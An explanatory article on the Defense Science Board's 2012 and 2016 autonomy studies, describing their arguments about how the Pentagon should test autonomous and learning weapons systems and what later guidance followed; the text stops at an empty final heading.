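# The Defense Science Board's 2012 and 2016 Autonomy Studies: What They Said About Testing

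## The two studies and how the Pentagon tests weapons

The Defense Science Board was a committee of outside experts that advised the US Secretary of Defense on science and technology until 2026, when a new board took its place. It published two studies of autonomous systems, meaning drones, vehicles and software that people allow to make some decisions within set bounds. These were *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), where DoD stands for the Department of Defense, and *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). In both, the board concluded that the Pentagon's ways of testing weapons did not suit machines that choose their own actions. In the second, it went further and called the existing methods inadequate for software that learns, meaning software that changes its behaviour as it takes in data or experience.

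### The Board and its two commissions

The Board's reports did not bind the department, and each carried a notice that its conclusions were not necessarily official policy. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Science Board; Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* (2015), the Board advised the Secretary of Defense and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics (the Under Secretary for acquisition). The Under Secretary for acquisition ran the development and purchase of weapons, and commissioned both studies.

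Ashton Carter, then the Under Secretary, ordered the first study on 29 March 2010, when the military was putting large numbers of drones and bomb-disposal robots into service for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He expected "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" and worried that the armed services would hold unmanned machines back with rules made for manned ones. One of the task force's nine jobs was to identify any special needs in testing, modelling and simulation. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory chaired the group, which finished gathering information in October 2011 and published its report in July 2012. It heard from the services, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and six large contractors, but its list of briefers includes nobody from the Pentagon's test offices.

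Frank Kendall, a later Under Secretary, ordered the second study because the technology was advancing quickly and spreading through private business as well as government. Inside Defense dates his memo to 17 November 2014. Tucker (2014), in *The Military's New Year's Resolution for Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the questions Kendall wanted answered, including what machines could not yet do autonomously, when a human had to step in, and how the department might widen its use of autonomy over the next two decades. Ruth David, a consultant, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force general at the Software Engineering Institute, chaired the group. It finished gathering information in August 2015, the month for which the Department of Defense had scheduled a two-week closed session in Irvine, California. The report is dated June 2016, and the department released it that August. Some official papers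 call it the 2014 summer study and others the 2015 summer study.

This time the briefers included Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The membership had also grown to more than fifty and included Murphy, Shields and several others from the first task force, so the second study is not an independent check on the first. Both groups included academics and people from companies that sell to the Pentagon. The companies included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 2012 and Boeing in 2016. One of the academics in 2012 was David Woods of Ohio State University, who had written for years about how automation surprises the people using it.

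In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved merging the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory committee. The merged board has a similar mission, which the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) describes as giving independent advice on the department's scientific, technological and innovative work.

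### More autonomy, sooner

Neither group wanted to slow the Pentagon's adoption of autonomy. Murphy and Shields told the Under Secretary that the services were underusing capabilities that already worked, such as automated take-off and landing. They gave several reasons, including that the services had rushed unmanned systems to war without enough training or support, and that operators did not trust a given machine to "operate as intended".

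The 2012 Defense Science Board task force traced some of that distrust to misunderstanding. Its members thought the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, when in fact people supervise every such system at some level. But they also thought some of the distrust was justified. They criticised many designs of the time as brittle, meaning liable to fail in conditions the designers hadn't anticipated, and they linked greater autonomy in weapons to new kinds of failure already seen in friendly-fire deaths.

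In their 2016 study for the Defense Science Board, David and Nielsen argued with more urgency that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value. They wrote that the department had to act immediately because adversaries could get the same technology. They treated trust as the central problem. The group expected that without it, the department would adopt autonomous systems only in extreme cases, such as missions that nobody could carry out otherwise. It also warned that either too much or too little trust leads people to misuse a machine.

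Both studies treat weak testing as an obstacle to fielding more autonomous systems, and better testing as a way to give commanders grounds for confidence. Both also raise concerns that tests let bad systems through and that they hold up good ones. More thorough tests would address the first problem but might well make the second worse.

### Developmental and operational testing

The Pentagon divides its testing into two kinds. The difference is easy to see with a simple weapon, such as an unguided, shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket. Its specification might require the warhead to pierce a certain thickness of steel at 300 metres, the launcher to work in arctic cold and desert heat, and fewer than one round in a hundred to misfire.

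Developmental testing checks the rocket against that list while engineers can still change the design. The manufacturer and the government's programme office freeze the rockets, heat them, drop them, shake them as a truck would, and fire them at steel plate from a fixed mount. The testers know beforehand what the correct result of each trial is. They can also calculate how many trials they need. If the true misfire rate were one in a hundred, the chance of 299 clean firings in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent, so 299 firings without a misfire give the testers 95 per cent confidence that the rocket meets its limit.

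Operational testing determines whether the weapon works for its mission. Testers give the rockets to an infantry platoon with ordinary training and send it out at night, in the rain, against moving vehicles and soldiers playing the enemy. They want to know whether the platoon stops the vehicles (the Pentagon calls this effectiveness) and whether it can carry, store and maintain the weapon in the field (suitability). A rocket can pass every developmental test and still fail operational testing. The sight might fog up, or the blast behind the launcher might make it too dangerous to fire from inside a building, where soldiers most need it.

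The 299-firing calculation works only if each round behaves like the others. That is a reasonable assumption for rockets off the same production line. It is less reasonable for a machine whose actions depend on what its sensors detect at the time, and it fails for software that keeps learning, because the version used in combat may differ from the one that was tested.

### The Director and the people who buy weapons

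Each armed service has its own agency to run operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the Director) oversees them all from the Secretary's office. Congress created the post in 1983. Before that, the official who oversaw operational testing worked under the Under Secretary for research and engineering, who was also responsible for developing the weapons.

A bad result in a field test can lead to budget cuts, delays or cancellation, so the people running a weapons programme have a motive to plan an easy test or soften the report. Congress, which funds the weapons, disliked this and wanted an account of how they performed from somebody with no stake in the purchase.

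Under the law in force when the two studies appeared, the President appointed the Director from civilian life and the Senate confirmed the choice. The Director could take a view straight to the Secretary without any other official's approval, and the law made the office independent of everyone responsible for acquisition. It also gave the Director three main powers over major weapon programmes:

- The Director had to approve the plan for operational testing before the test began.
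- The Director had a right to the department's records and data on the tests.
- The Director reported to the Secretary and to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether it showed the weapon to be effective and suitable for combat. A programme could not move past low-rate production until this report was in.

The Secretary could buy a weapon even after reading a damning report on it, though Congress would have read the same report.

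The law also let the Director advise on developmental testing but not take charge of it. This kept the official who judged finished weapons from helping to shape them. It also meant that no test official below the Secretary could redesign both developmental and operational testing alone, which complicated the question of whom the two studies should address. The 2012 task force sent its testing recommendations, including those on operational testing, to the Under Secretary for acquisition, who was in charge of buying weapons. In the 2016 study, only Recommendation 3, on software that learns, named the Director, along with the office for developmental testing.

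### Two definitions of autonomy

The groups also defined autonomy differently. The 2012 Defense Science Board task force used a very broad definition, under which any capability that people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous. It traced the engineering use of the word back to the spinning-ball governor that kept steam engines at a steady speed. It complained that the services were wasting time and money on competing definitions and on scales of "levels of autonomy". It thought the human and the machine should be studied working together, since one system might do some jobs alone while leaving others to its operator.

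The introduction to the 2016 Defense Science Board study defines autonomy more strictly than the 2012 study does. Under that definition, a system that follows fixed rules with no deviation is only automated. To be autonomous, it must be able to "compose and select among different courses of action", using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. The 2016 study's closing summary gives a looser working definition, close to the 2012 one, in which autonomy is the delegation of a decision to an entity that may act within specific boundaries.

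Murphy and Shields's list of proven autonomous capabilities includes a drone flying home when it loses its radio link. Suppose the drone follows a simple rule: after sixty seconds without a signal, it climbs to a set height, follows a stored route back and lands. The drone is autonomous by the 2012 definition, because people have delegated the return to it, but only automated by the stricter 2016 definition.

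Suppose a second drone has no stored route. When the link drops, its software takes account of fuel, weather, other aircraft and known air defences, then chooses whether to fly home by a new route, land somewhere else, circle until the signal returns, or finish the mission. This drone is autonomous by both definitions.

A tester can handle the first drone much like the rocket. The tester cuts the link at different points in the flight and checks the delay, height and route against the specification. After a software update, the tester can repeat the same flights and expect the same results. But if ten factors bear on the second drone's choice and each can take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, which is too many to fly on any test range. Often there won't be a single right answer either. Going home and circling might both be sensible, so the tester has to judge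 whether the drone chose well, given what its sensors had picked up.

The stricter definition is more useful for identifying the systems that need new test methods. The broader one is also useful to testers because it keeps their attention on the operator. Even with the simple drone, they should check whether the ground crew understands that the aircraft has turned back and knows what to do when the link returns.

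Systems with fixed behaviour still need thorough testing. The 2016 group listed return-to-base modes among the design features that an adversary could exploit. A developmental test might show that the simple drone flies home every time it loses its signal, as specified. In an operational test, an opposing force could use a radio jammer to send the drone home whenever it liked.

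## Behaviour that cannot be scripted: the 2012 report

The 2012 Defense Science Board task force based its case on a description of how the Pentagon's testers worked. They performed an action, measured the response, compared it with a written specification, and repeated the process. After a change, they did regression testing, which meant rerunning earlier tests to see whether anything had broken. Some agencies expected to check every requirement this way.

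The method depends on the tester knowing the right answer in advance, and the task force argued that with an autonomous system the tester often doesn't. The software reacts to its surroundings and makes decisions that are "non-scripted, but bounded", meaning that it chooses within limits set by its designers. Nobody can list all the conditions it might meet in a complex environment, or write down the correct response to each.

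The task force concluded that testers should judge whether the machine achieves its mission's goals, and should leave it free to change its plan on the way. They should also collect enough data to check whether its decisions were sound. Suppose a drone sent to photograph a bridge flies straight past an air-defence battery that happens to be switched off. It gets its photographs, so a tester who scores only the mission would record a success and miss a serious fault in the drone's choice of route.

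The task force's executive summary called this behaviour "non-deterministic", which confuses non-determinism with unpredictability. A program is non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs. Plenty of autonomous software is deterministic, and a tester who replayed a recording of its sensor data would see the same choice every time. But wind, light and traffic never repeat exactly on a test range, so even a deterministic machine can surprise its testers.

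### Ten million combinations

The task force gave no figure for the number of conditions, but the earlier invented example of a drone that weighs ten factors, each with five possible values, shows the scale. Those factors have 9,765,625 possible combinations, and testing them all at ten a day would take about 2,700 years.

Nobody tests weapons that way, though, autonomous or not. In the *FY 2012 Annual Report* of the Director's office (DOT&E), Michael Gilmore required testers to use "design of experiments", a statistical method for choosing a small set of trials that covers a wide range of conditions. In the drone example, fewer than fifty well-chosen flights can include every pair of values. If strong wind and low fuel together lead to a bad choice, at least one of those flights will have both.

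Testers can learn little about the untested combinations from such a sample unless the machine behaves similarly in similar conditions. The range of an artillery shell changes gradually with temperature, so testers can fire it at a few temperatures and estimate the rest. A drone's software, however, might switch from flying home to landing in a field because one reading crossed a threshold, and only if three other conditions also hold. Testers therefore need to know something about how the software decides before they can pick the right trials. The task force similarly wrote that poor understanding of how these systems make decisions limited the testers' ability to adapt.

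Judging by missions can also require more trials, which the task force didn't discuss. Gilmore warned that yes-or-no measures, such as whether a weapon hits its target, need large samples. Testers can measure the typical miss distance with about a third as many trials. Mission success is also a yes-or-no measure, so testers who use it will need larger samples unless they also record quantities such as time taken or distance from a threat.

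### What the testers lacked

The task force wanted testers to have models that predict what a machine will do, including how it will react when one of its parts fails. It accepted that these predictions would never be certain, and said that they had to come with an indication of their uncertainty. Its example was Watson, the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which gave its best answer, the basis for it and a level of confidence. The task force wanted test teams to have the same kind of information when planning and running trials.

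The comparison is loose. Watson rated its own answers, and the quizmaster could mark each one immediately, so it was easy to check whether answers given with 80 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time. A test team needs a separate model of somebody else's machine and has far fewer trials to check it against. The task force didn't explain how to build such a model. It noted that prediction matters even more when several machines work together, because each machine's decisions may affect the others'.

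Autonomous systems are also harder to test when they work with people. The task force expected these systems to become more like teammates, exchanging information with humans. Testers had only limited ways to measure that exchange or its effect on decisions, especially when messages arrived late. If an aircraft's operator ignores a correct warning, the cause might be a confusing display or a long history of false alarms, and testers can't tell which from a log of the aircraft's speed and position.

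Better instruments would help with this. They would also help testers tell a bad decision from a reasonable decision based on a wrong picture of the world. An autonomous machine builds that picture from its sensors, so testers have to record what the machine perceived and compare it with what was there. The task force called for recording equipment that fits inside a vehicle or doesn't interfere with it, and for tracking systems that work without GPS. It also said the test workforce needed new skills in robotics, artificial intelligence, networking and systems engineering.

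Range safety was the most concrete gap. Test ranges protect people by keeping an unmanned vehicle inside an area planned around its scripted path. When a vehicle left the path, safety staff often aborted the test, and in many cases the range's termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. This makes sense for a rocket, which has almost certainly malfunctioned if it leaves its path. But an autonomous drone might leave its path to avoid a storm, as its designers intended, and safety staff would then end the test before they could observe how well the drone handled it.

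Some ranges had a more flexible system, mostly for long-range missiles. These ranges estimated the danger to the public, range workers and valuable equipment from how the missile moved and how it could fail. The task force thought this approach would be hard to extend to autonomous systems because nobody could model their behaviour well enough. Testers need flights to build the model, but they can't get permission for the flights without it. They could start in a small or empty area and widen it as the data came in, but that would take more time and flights.

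### Levels of autonomy and brittleness

The task force also objected to the scales of "levels of autonomy" that the services were using to plan new machines. It traced most of them to early work for NASA by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who had wanted terms for how a human and a computer were sharing a job at a given moment. Military planners had instead used his levels as stages of development, with a more advanced vehicle at each stage.

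One machine can operate at several levels of autonomy at once. A drone may steer itself while a person operates its camera, and the division of work may change between take-off and landing. A tester therefore can't determine from a single level for the whole vehicle which decisions to examine, or when. The task force added that the scales drew designers' attention to the computer and away from the displays and controls that let people supervise it.

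Murphy and Shields (2012), in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, told the department to "abandon" the levels of autonomy. They proposed a framework in which designers would assign each decision to the human or the computer, for each kind of user and each phase of the mission. Designers would also have to state what they gave up for better performance.

The most important of these trade-offs for testing is between doing very well in expected conditions and coping with unexpected ones. A system tuned too closely to the conditions its designers expected becomes brittle. Suppose two drones each complete 95 per cent of their missions in light wind, but in strong wind one completes 85 per cent and the other only 20 per cent. The second is far more brittle, but they would score the same in a test in light wind.

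The task force wanted programmes to measure brittleness early in development as well as in formal testing, because the services had previously discovered the problem late and added people to work around it. Planners had expected to run 20 drone patrols and then faced demand for 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for a single patrol to need 170 support people. The task force said designers needed a formal measure of brittleness but didn't supply one.

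### Whether the drones in service had been tested

The task force wrote that no unmanned, autonomous system had "formally completed" operational testing before its release to the field, and that the technologies in service had "by-passed the formal test process". The Director's reports support part of this.

Predator, the Air Force's best-known drone of the period, had operated in Bosnia since 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but the Air Force did not run its operational test until October 2000. In DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002), Thomas Christie, then the Director, judged Predator neither effective nor suitable as tested. Its errors in locating targets were about twice the permitted size, and bad weather grounded it three times. The Air Force's own test centre considered the same limitations but judged the aircraft effective.

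Christie attributed the contrast with Predator's apparent success in the field to how people used it there. Commanders gave it jobs within its known limits, and operators had found ways around many of its faults. The Air Force was also testing Predator with Hellfire missiles, but it described that work as experimental and gave Christie's office no results.

The Air Force similarly fielded Reaper, a later armed drone, before there had been enough realistic testing for the Director to assess it fully, according to DOT&E's *MQ-9*. After the full operational test, the Director found Reaper suitable and effective at attacking targets, according to DOT&E's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)*.

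The Air Force was already using an earlier version of Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, when it began the operational test of the Block 30 version in October 2010. DOT&E's *Global Hawk* dates the end of that test to January 2011 and the deployment of Block 30 to three overseas commands to "early 2011". Block 30 therefore seems to have been tested before it was deployed, though the Director didn't publish his findings until May.

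The Army's smaller Shadow drone looks like a counterexample. Its first operational test, in April 2001, was premature, and the Army downgraded it to a limited trial after two accidents. The Army ran a second test in April and May 2002, according to DOT&E's *Shadow 200 Tactical Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (TUAV)*. DOT&E's *Shadow TUAS* dates the full-production decision to September 2002 and lists 99 systems fielded between then and late 2010. The first four production systems had gone to Arizona for trials and then to Texas for operational testing, according to Army Technology's *Shadow 200 UAV*. Shadow uses an automatic landing system, so it has an autonomous capability under the task force's broad definition.

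The task force named no systems when it made its claim, and it may have had a narrower group in mind. All four drones were tested, although Predator and Reaper were fielded first. Testing first did not guarantee a good weapon. The Director found Shadow unsuitable because of its crashes, hard landings and engine replacements, but the Army still put it into full production.

These tests also provide little evidence about machines that choose their own actions. The Director's main complaints concerned weather, radios, engines, sensors and spare parts. Even Global Hawk, which flew with little manual control, followed detailed plans. In DOT&E's *RQ-4B Global Hawk Block 30 Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2011), Gilmore noted that a new mission took four weeks to plan, and recommended adding a way to upload new plans after take-off. The task force's argument about unscripted behaviour was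 mostly a forecast about later machines.

### Missions were already part of operational testing

Arguably, the test offices already did what the task force was asking for. Christie had promised in 2002 to report on weapons in a "mission context as opposed to specification compliance". Ten years later Gilmore mocked requirements that had nothing to do with fighting. One ground combat vehicle had to seat nine passengers, fit inside a C-130 transport aircraft and carry a particular radio, and he pointed out that a passenger van could have done the same. He wanted to know whether a unit equipped with the weapon could accomplish its mission.

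His office's tests reflected this. For Global Hawk, the test team developed 19 variations of its mission scenarios, and controllers changed missions and targets while crews were flying. Soldiers and pilots in operational tests have always made choices that no tester scripted. Repeating an action and checking it against a specification belongs mainly to developmental testing, which the task force did not clearly separate from operational testing.

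Mission-based tests can also catch problems that specification checks miss. In August 2011 the Air Force halted a later operational test of Global Hawk because of a serious fault in the aircraft's control software. Developmental testers had already found the fault but had underestimated its effect on real missions.

The objection is right about the format of operational tests, but testers still need to choose the missions differently and examine the decisions behind the results. The services train and qualify pilots separately, so a test of a new crewed fighter doesn't have to establish that the pilot has good judgement. In an autonomous aircraft, some of that judgement is part of the product being tested. People also tend to use common sense in new situations, so a pilot who handles 19 missions sensibly will probably handle the twentieth, but brittle software may not.

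### Five research topics and two versions of the request

The task force addressed its main testing recommendation to the Under Secretary for acquisition. It listed five topics:

- ways to define test cases and expected results when nobody can list every condition or predict every response
- ways to measure whether people trust the system to work with its human supervisor as intended
- ways to make the basis of the machine's decisions clearer to its users
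- realistic test environments
- simulation good enough to support meaningful tests

The list appears twice in the report, with small differences. In the executive summary, the second topic also includes confirming that the machine performs as intended. This addition is important because a crew can trust an unreliable machine. The fourth topic in the summary is about involving everyone the system affects, including higher commanders, while in chapter 4 it is about reproducing and describing realistic operating conditions.

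The recommendations that accompany the two lists differ more than the lists do. In the executive summary, the task force recommended that the Under Secretary establish a research programme to create the new test technologies. In chapter 4, it recommended only a review of existing test technology programmes to make sure they covered autonomous systems. The review would include the programmes of the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges.

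The Pentagon had been paying for this kind of work for a decade. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1, RDT&E Programs* (2001) lists $16 million for a new test science and technology programme in fiscal year 2002. Christie said the programme was meant to bring advanced technology to testing and connect the ranges with universities. The Under Secretary could have met the request in chapter 4 at little cost by reviewing such programmes and adjusting their priorities, whereas a new research programme would have needed its own money and staff. The task force attached no budget or deadline to either request, though in both places it expected that the department would probably have to improve its operational test ranges after the research.

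## Software that learns: the 2016 study and its recommendation to the Director

The 2012 task force worried about software whose actions testers can't script. In 2016, David and Nielsen's group also worried about software that keeps changing after testing ends. In their report for the Defense Science Board, they called the Pentagon's testing methods "inadequate" for software that learns and adapts.

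The 2016 study argued that learning software may find better answers than its testers had in mind. Testers therefore have no single correct answer to check against, and they can't test the software exhaustively. The study concluded that testers should keep evaluating the software for as long as it is in use.

The 2012 task force had said much the same about autonomous software in general. Learning also makes test results go out of date. The group noted that a learning system's behaviour depends on the sequence of its experiences. Suppose two drones start out identical, but one patrols a desert and the other a coast. After a month they may react differently to the same fishing boat, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

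### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers fly a learning drone 300 times with its learning switched off, and it never fails. If the flights are independent and representative of its real missions, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the anti-tank rocket. That night they switch the learning back on and the drone updates itself from the day's data, so the 300 flights tested a version that nobody will use again.

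The old result is still of some use if the testers know how much the drone has changed. If the two versions would get different results on no more than 2 per cent of missions, the new one can fail at most 2 percentage points more often, so the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. But the testers need evidence for that 2 per cent, and they can't get it from the size of the update, because a small change in software can cause a large change in behaviour. Flying all 300 missions again after every weekly update would take 15,600 flights a year.

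### Simulation with live checks

The group wanted programmes to do most of this work by simulation, for autonomous systems in general as well as those that learn. Engineers would model the machine and its surroundings, run thousands of cases, and measure how often the simulated machine met the required standard. Testers would then put the real machine through corner cases, which are combinations of conditions at the edges of what it should handle. If the real and simulated results matched, the testers would have reason to trust the simulated runs they couldn't repeat live.

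This works only if the model stays up to date. The group complained that some programmes built models to compare early designs and then didn't revise them as the design changed. It also wanted the department to have full access to the models and their data, and to include an enemy's likely countermeasures in the tests.

The group said companies had already used this approach successfully. It cited Israel Aerospace Industries, which had run many trials in the robot simulator Gazebo, but the group gave no figures for how closely the simulated results matched those of real machines.

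Without that comparison, even a huge number of simulated runs can mislead. If a simulated drone completes 30,000 flights without failing, its simulated failure rate is probably below 0.01 per cent. But suppose the simulator leaves out low sun, which blinds the real drone's camera and makes it crash on 2 per cent of flights. The real failure rate is then at least 2 per cent. Thirty live flights chosen at random would have a 55 per cent chance of missing the problem. Testing corner cases would reveal it sooner, but only if the testers had thought to include low sun.

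In the 2016 annual report of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, Gilmore wrote that nobody should accredit a simulation for operational testing before rigorously comparing its predictions with live data. The Navy had asked to cut the live shots of a new anti-ship missile from twelve to six. Gilmore refused, partly because six shots would be too few to reveal differences between the missile and its simulation.

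After each update to learning software, testers could rerun the simulated cases at far less cost than flying them. They would sometimes have to repeat the live checks too, for instance if a drone had learned to navigate by shadows, which the simulator drew crudely because no earlier version used them.

### A second processor on board

The group also described a way to test new software on real missions. Some systems, such as the Navy's Aegis combat system, carry an extra processor alongside the one that runs the displays and controls the equipment. The extra processor runs a new function and shows the operator its effect before engineers install the function in the main system. It can also record data for later analysis, check commands and help crews rehearse missions. Similarly, a robot could carry a simulator, run each command in it first and reject any that would break the robot's operating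 rules.

A new version of a learning program could run this way for weeks, receiving real sensor data without controlling anything, while testers compared its choices with those of the version in control. But the comparison is only straightforward until the two versions first disagree. If the old version turns left where the new one would have turned right, all later sensor data reflects the left turn. Testers still need a simulation or a live trial to find out where the right turn leads.

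### Starting with logistics

The group proposed experimenting with these methods in military supply. If a unit orders spare parts that several depots hold, there may be several acceptable plans for sending them. Testers can still compare the plans on urgency, transport and packing, and experienced logisticians can quickly judge whether a plan is good.

Developers would first release software that did the basic job of filling orders. Later versions might anticipate orders, for example by sending supplies early when bad weather was forecast for the following week. Users would try each version and report back. If a version behaved unacceptably, the developers would restore the previous one.

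Between releases, the software would face invented supply problems in a simulation that included human mistakes. The test system would score the software's plans and track whether they improved. Simple regression tests might be enough at first, but the group expected the test system to need more knowledge as the software took on more tasks.

Logistics is a sensible place to start because results are quick and easy to measure. For the same reason, success there would prove little about weapons. Restoring last week's software fixes a bad delivery plan before much harm is done, but it can't recall a missile that has already been launched. The group recognised that other applications would be harder to test, and offered the testbed as a source of lessons for them.

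### Groups of machines

Some behaviour appears only when several machines work together, even if none of them learns. The group called this emergent behaviour. Designers may want it, as when drones spread out to search an area without being assigned places. Testers have to show that it happens when it should and that an enemy can't trigger a harmful version of it.

Ten drones that each keep their distance from their neighbours and move away from enemy radar might all pass their tests individually. An enemy could still herd all ten into a narrow valley by switching on a few cheap decoy radars. To find this fault, testers would have to fly or simulate the whole group against an opponent who was looking for it. The 2016 study offered no method for doing this and called for research.

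The 2016 study also called for research on how to decide when a learning machine is ready for use, perhaps starting from how people qualify other people. Pilots learn throughout their careers, and air forces handle this with licences, supervised flights and repeated checks. The comparison is more useful for deciding how often to retest software than for deciding what to retest, because a pilot who learns a new manoeuvre doesn't usually forget how to land, whereas retraining software for one task can make it worse at another.

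### Trustworthiness and calibrated trust

The group distinguished between a trustworthy machine, which does its job competently and reliably, and calibrated trust, which means that people rely on the machine as much as its performance justifies. Suppose a drone identifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time by day but only 60 per cent at night. An operator with calibrated trust would usually accept its daytime reports and check the ones it makes at night. Accepting every report would be over-trust, while rechecking every daytime report would be under-trust and would waste time.

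If an update raises the drone's night-time accuracy to 90 per cent, the operator's habits are out of date. The same is true if an update makes the daytime reports worse, and the outdated habits are then more dangerous. Learning can therefore make the crew's experience invalid, as well as the test results.

The 2016 study suggested giving people a record of the machine's training, like a colleague's service record, and having crews rehearse missions with the machine. It also called for machines to indicate when they were operating outside the conditions they could handle. It cited airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb. Testers can't find such problems by testing the machine alone.

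### Recommendations 3, 4 and 5

In Recommendation 3, the group asked the Director, working with the developmental test office, to "establish a new T&E [test and evaluation] paradigm" for software that learns. It suggested borrowing good commercial practices and developing new methods for cases where the correct answer changes with context, experience and new data. The recommendation contains little else. The group didn't say what the finished method should look like, and the recommendation doesn't mention the logistics testbed.

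Recommendation 4 is more detailed, but the group addressed it to the department's "test and evaluation community", which has no single head. The group asked for a new approach to testing that covers the whole life of an autonomous system. Testers would start early and continue after fielding, use both live and simulated trials, and include cyberattacks and electronic warfare. They would also build up sets of test data and write standards for continuous verification and validation, which means repeatedly checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need.

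In Recommendation 5, the group told the Under Secretary for acquisition to require a consistent simulation strategy for each system, from first design through testing, training and operations. This is the easiest of these recommendations to enforce because it names one official with authority over weapons programmes and a document that each programme could produce.

None of the testing recommendations has a deadline or a budget. By contrast, the group asked DARPA for a five-year series of competitions on detecting intrusions into internet-connected devices, at an estimated $80 million, and for six annual competitions on protecting autonomous vehicles from cyberattack, at $60 million. The cost of a competition is easier to estimate than the cost of changing test practice. Even so, David and Nielsen had described their department-wide recommendations, including those on testing, as far more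 important and urgent than any single programme.

### Should the two kinds of testing stay separate?

The group also criticised the department's strong separation of developmental from operational testing, which it thought conflicted with the best methods for managing learning software. Commercial developers release a basic version early, learn from its users, and then add and test new functions in small steps. A traditional weapons programme finishes most of its development before operational testers evaluate the system, but software that changes every week may never have a finished version for them to evaluate.

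Gilmore agreed with part of this. He wrote in 2016 that integrated developmental and operational testing was "the exception and not the rule", and that more complex and autonomous systems would need "continuous and integrated testing". He said one obstacle was getting machines close enough to the production version in time for realistic tests.

The existing rules allowed combined tests. The Navy, with help from the Director's office, had created a shared programme for testing how ships defend themselves against cruise missiles. It combined the developmental and operational requirements for several ships and systems. According to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, this saved $240 million of the $1.1 billion that the Navy had expected to spend between 2005 and 2015.

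Gilmore defended independent judgement of test results, and his best example was an unmanned vehicle that towed a sonar to hunt for mines. In 2013 Navy officials told Congress that its reliability was well above the requirement of 75 hours between serious failures. Gilmore's office calculated 31.3 hours. The Under Secretary's annual reports on developmental testing nevertheless used 75.3 hours, which Gilmore considered inflated. The Navy cancelled the programme in 2016 after an independent review.

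Gilmore was defending his own office, but the case also helps to settle the dispute. His estimate followed combined developmental and integrated testing, and he blamed the Navy's higher figure on faulty analysis. He and the Navy disagreed about what the tests meant, and separate trials weren't needed to reveal that. The Pentagon could therefore share tests and data between developmental and operational testers while letting the Director reach his own conclusions. The risk is that operational testers who help plan every update become less willing to criticise it.

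Gilmore also rejected complaints that operational testing delays programmes. In one case, he replied that three operational tests had taken five months out of nine years. That defence works well for a programme with three major releases, but less well for one that updates its software every month.

The group acknowledged a bigger weakness in the commercial comparison. Companies can often simplify their machines' surroundings, leave the hard cases to people and, except in cyberspace, assume that nobody is trying to defeat the technology. They also get constant feedback from users, whereas a ship's missile defences may go years without facing a real attack.

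Learning creates another vulnerability, because an enemy can "mis-train" the software by showing it misleading situations. The enemy might send harmless boats along the same route for weeks, until the software treats boats there as normal, and then send an armed one. Commercial practice is a good model for testing small changes often, but the Pentagon would have to add an enemy to the tests.

### Freezing the software

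The Pentagon could avoid much of this by switching off learning before a system enters service. The 2016 study allowed for both machines that keep learning during missions and machines that only apply what they have already learned. If a system's behaviour is fixed, the 300 clean flights are evidence about the version that crews will use. But the system can't adapt to a new kind of jamming until the next release. Its performance can also drop while its software stays the same, for example if the enemy repaints its vehicles.

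Recent Pentagon rules mostly assume that software will change version by version. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Director's office tells testers to assess a trained model "when intended learning is complete". Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, including during the tests, and must track the versions. Testers must also support ways of returning to an earlier version if a fielded system misbehaves. They keep one set of test data secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to pass.

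The office wrote these procedures mainly for supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers. It put off covering generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, until test methods for them mature.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that systems can keep learning in operation and calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". It calls for evaluations that cover more than the version tested. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats learning as a separate test problem and includes testing after the military has accepted a system.

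*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included staff from the Pentagon's AI office, likewise allows for both periodic retraining and learning in use. It calls for monitoring, repeated tests and careful version control in either case. Guidance like this shows that the Pentagon is preparing for both, but it does not show how many weapons in service learn as they operate.

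AI agents, which use tools and can remember earlier work, are also making the line between frozen and learning software less clear. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory can differ from one week to the next without an announced update, even though its underlying model may be frozen. For example, a planning agent might record that a road is flooded and keep avoiding it long after the water has gone.

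In June 2026 the War Department launched Agent Network, in which agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing throughout development and use. If such agents keep memories between tasks, testers will have to control the memory as well as the model. They could wipe the memory before each mission, but the agent would then lose anything useful it had learned.

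## What the Pentagon did with the recommendations

The Defense Science Board could only advise, so the Pentagon didn't have to act on either study. The department later did several things the Board had recommended, but it's often unclear whether the recommendations were the reason. Some of the work was already under way before the first study came out. INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, hosts a draft research plan from about 2010 for testing unmanned and autonomous systems, which lists that study as a new project. The timing of a change therefore isn't enough to show that the Board influenced it, and firm credit requires a document that makes the connection.

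### Research into test methods

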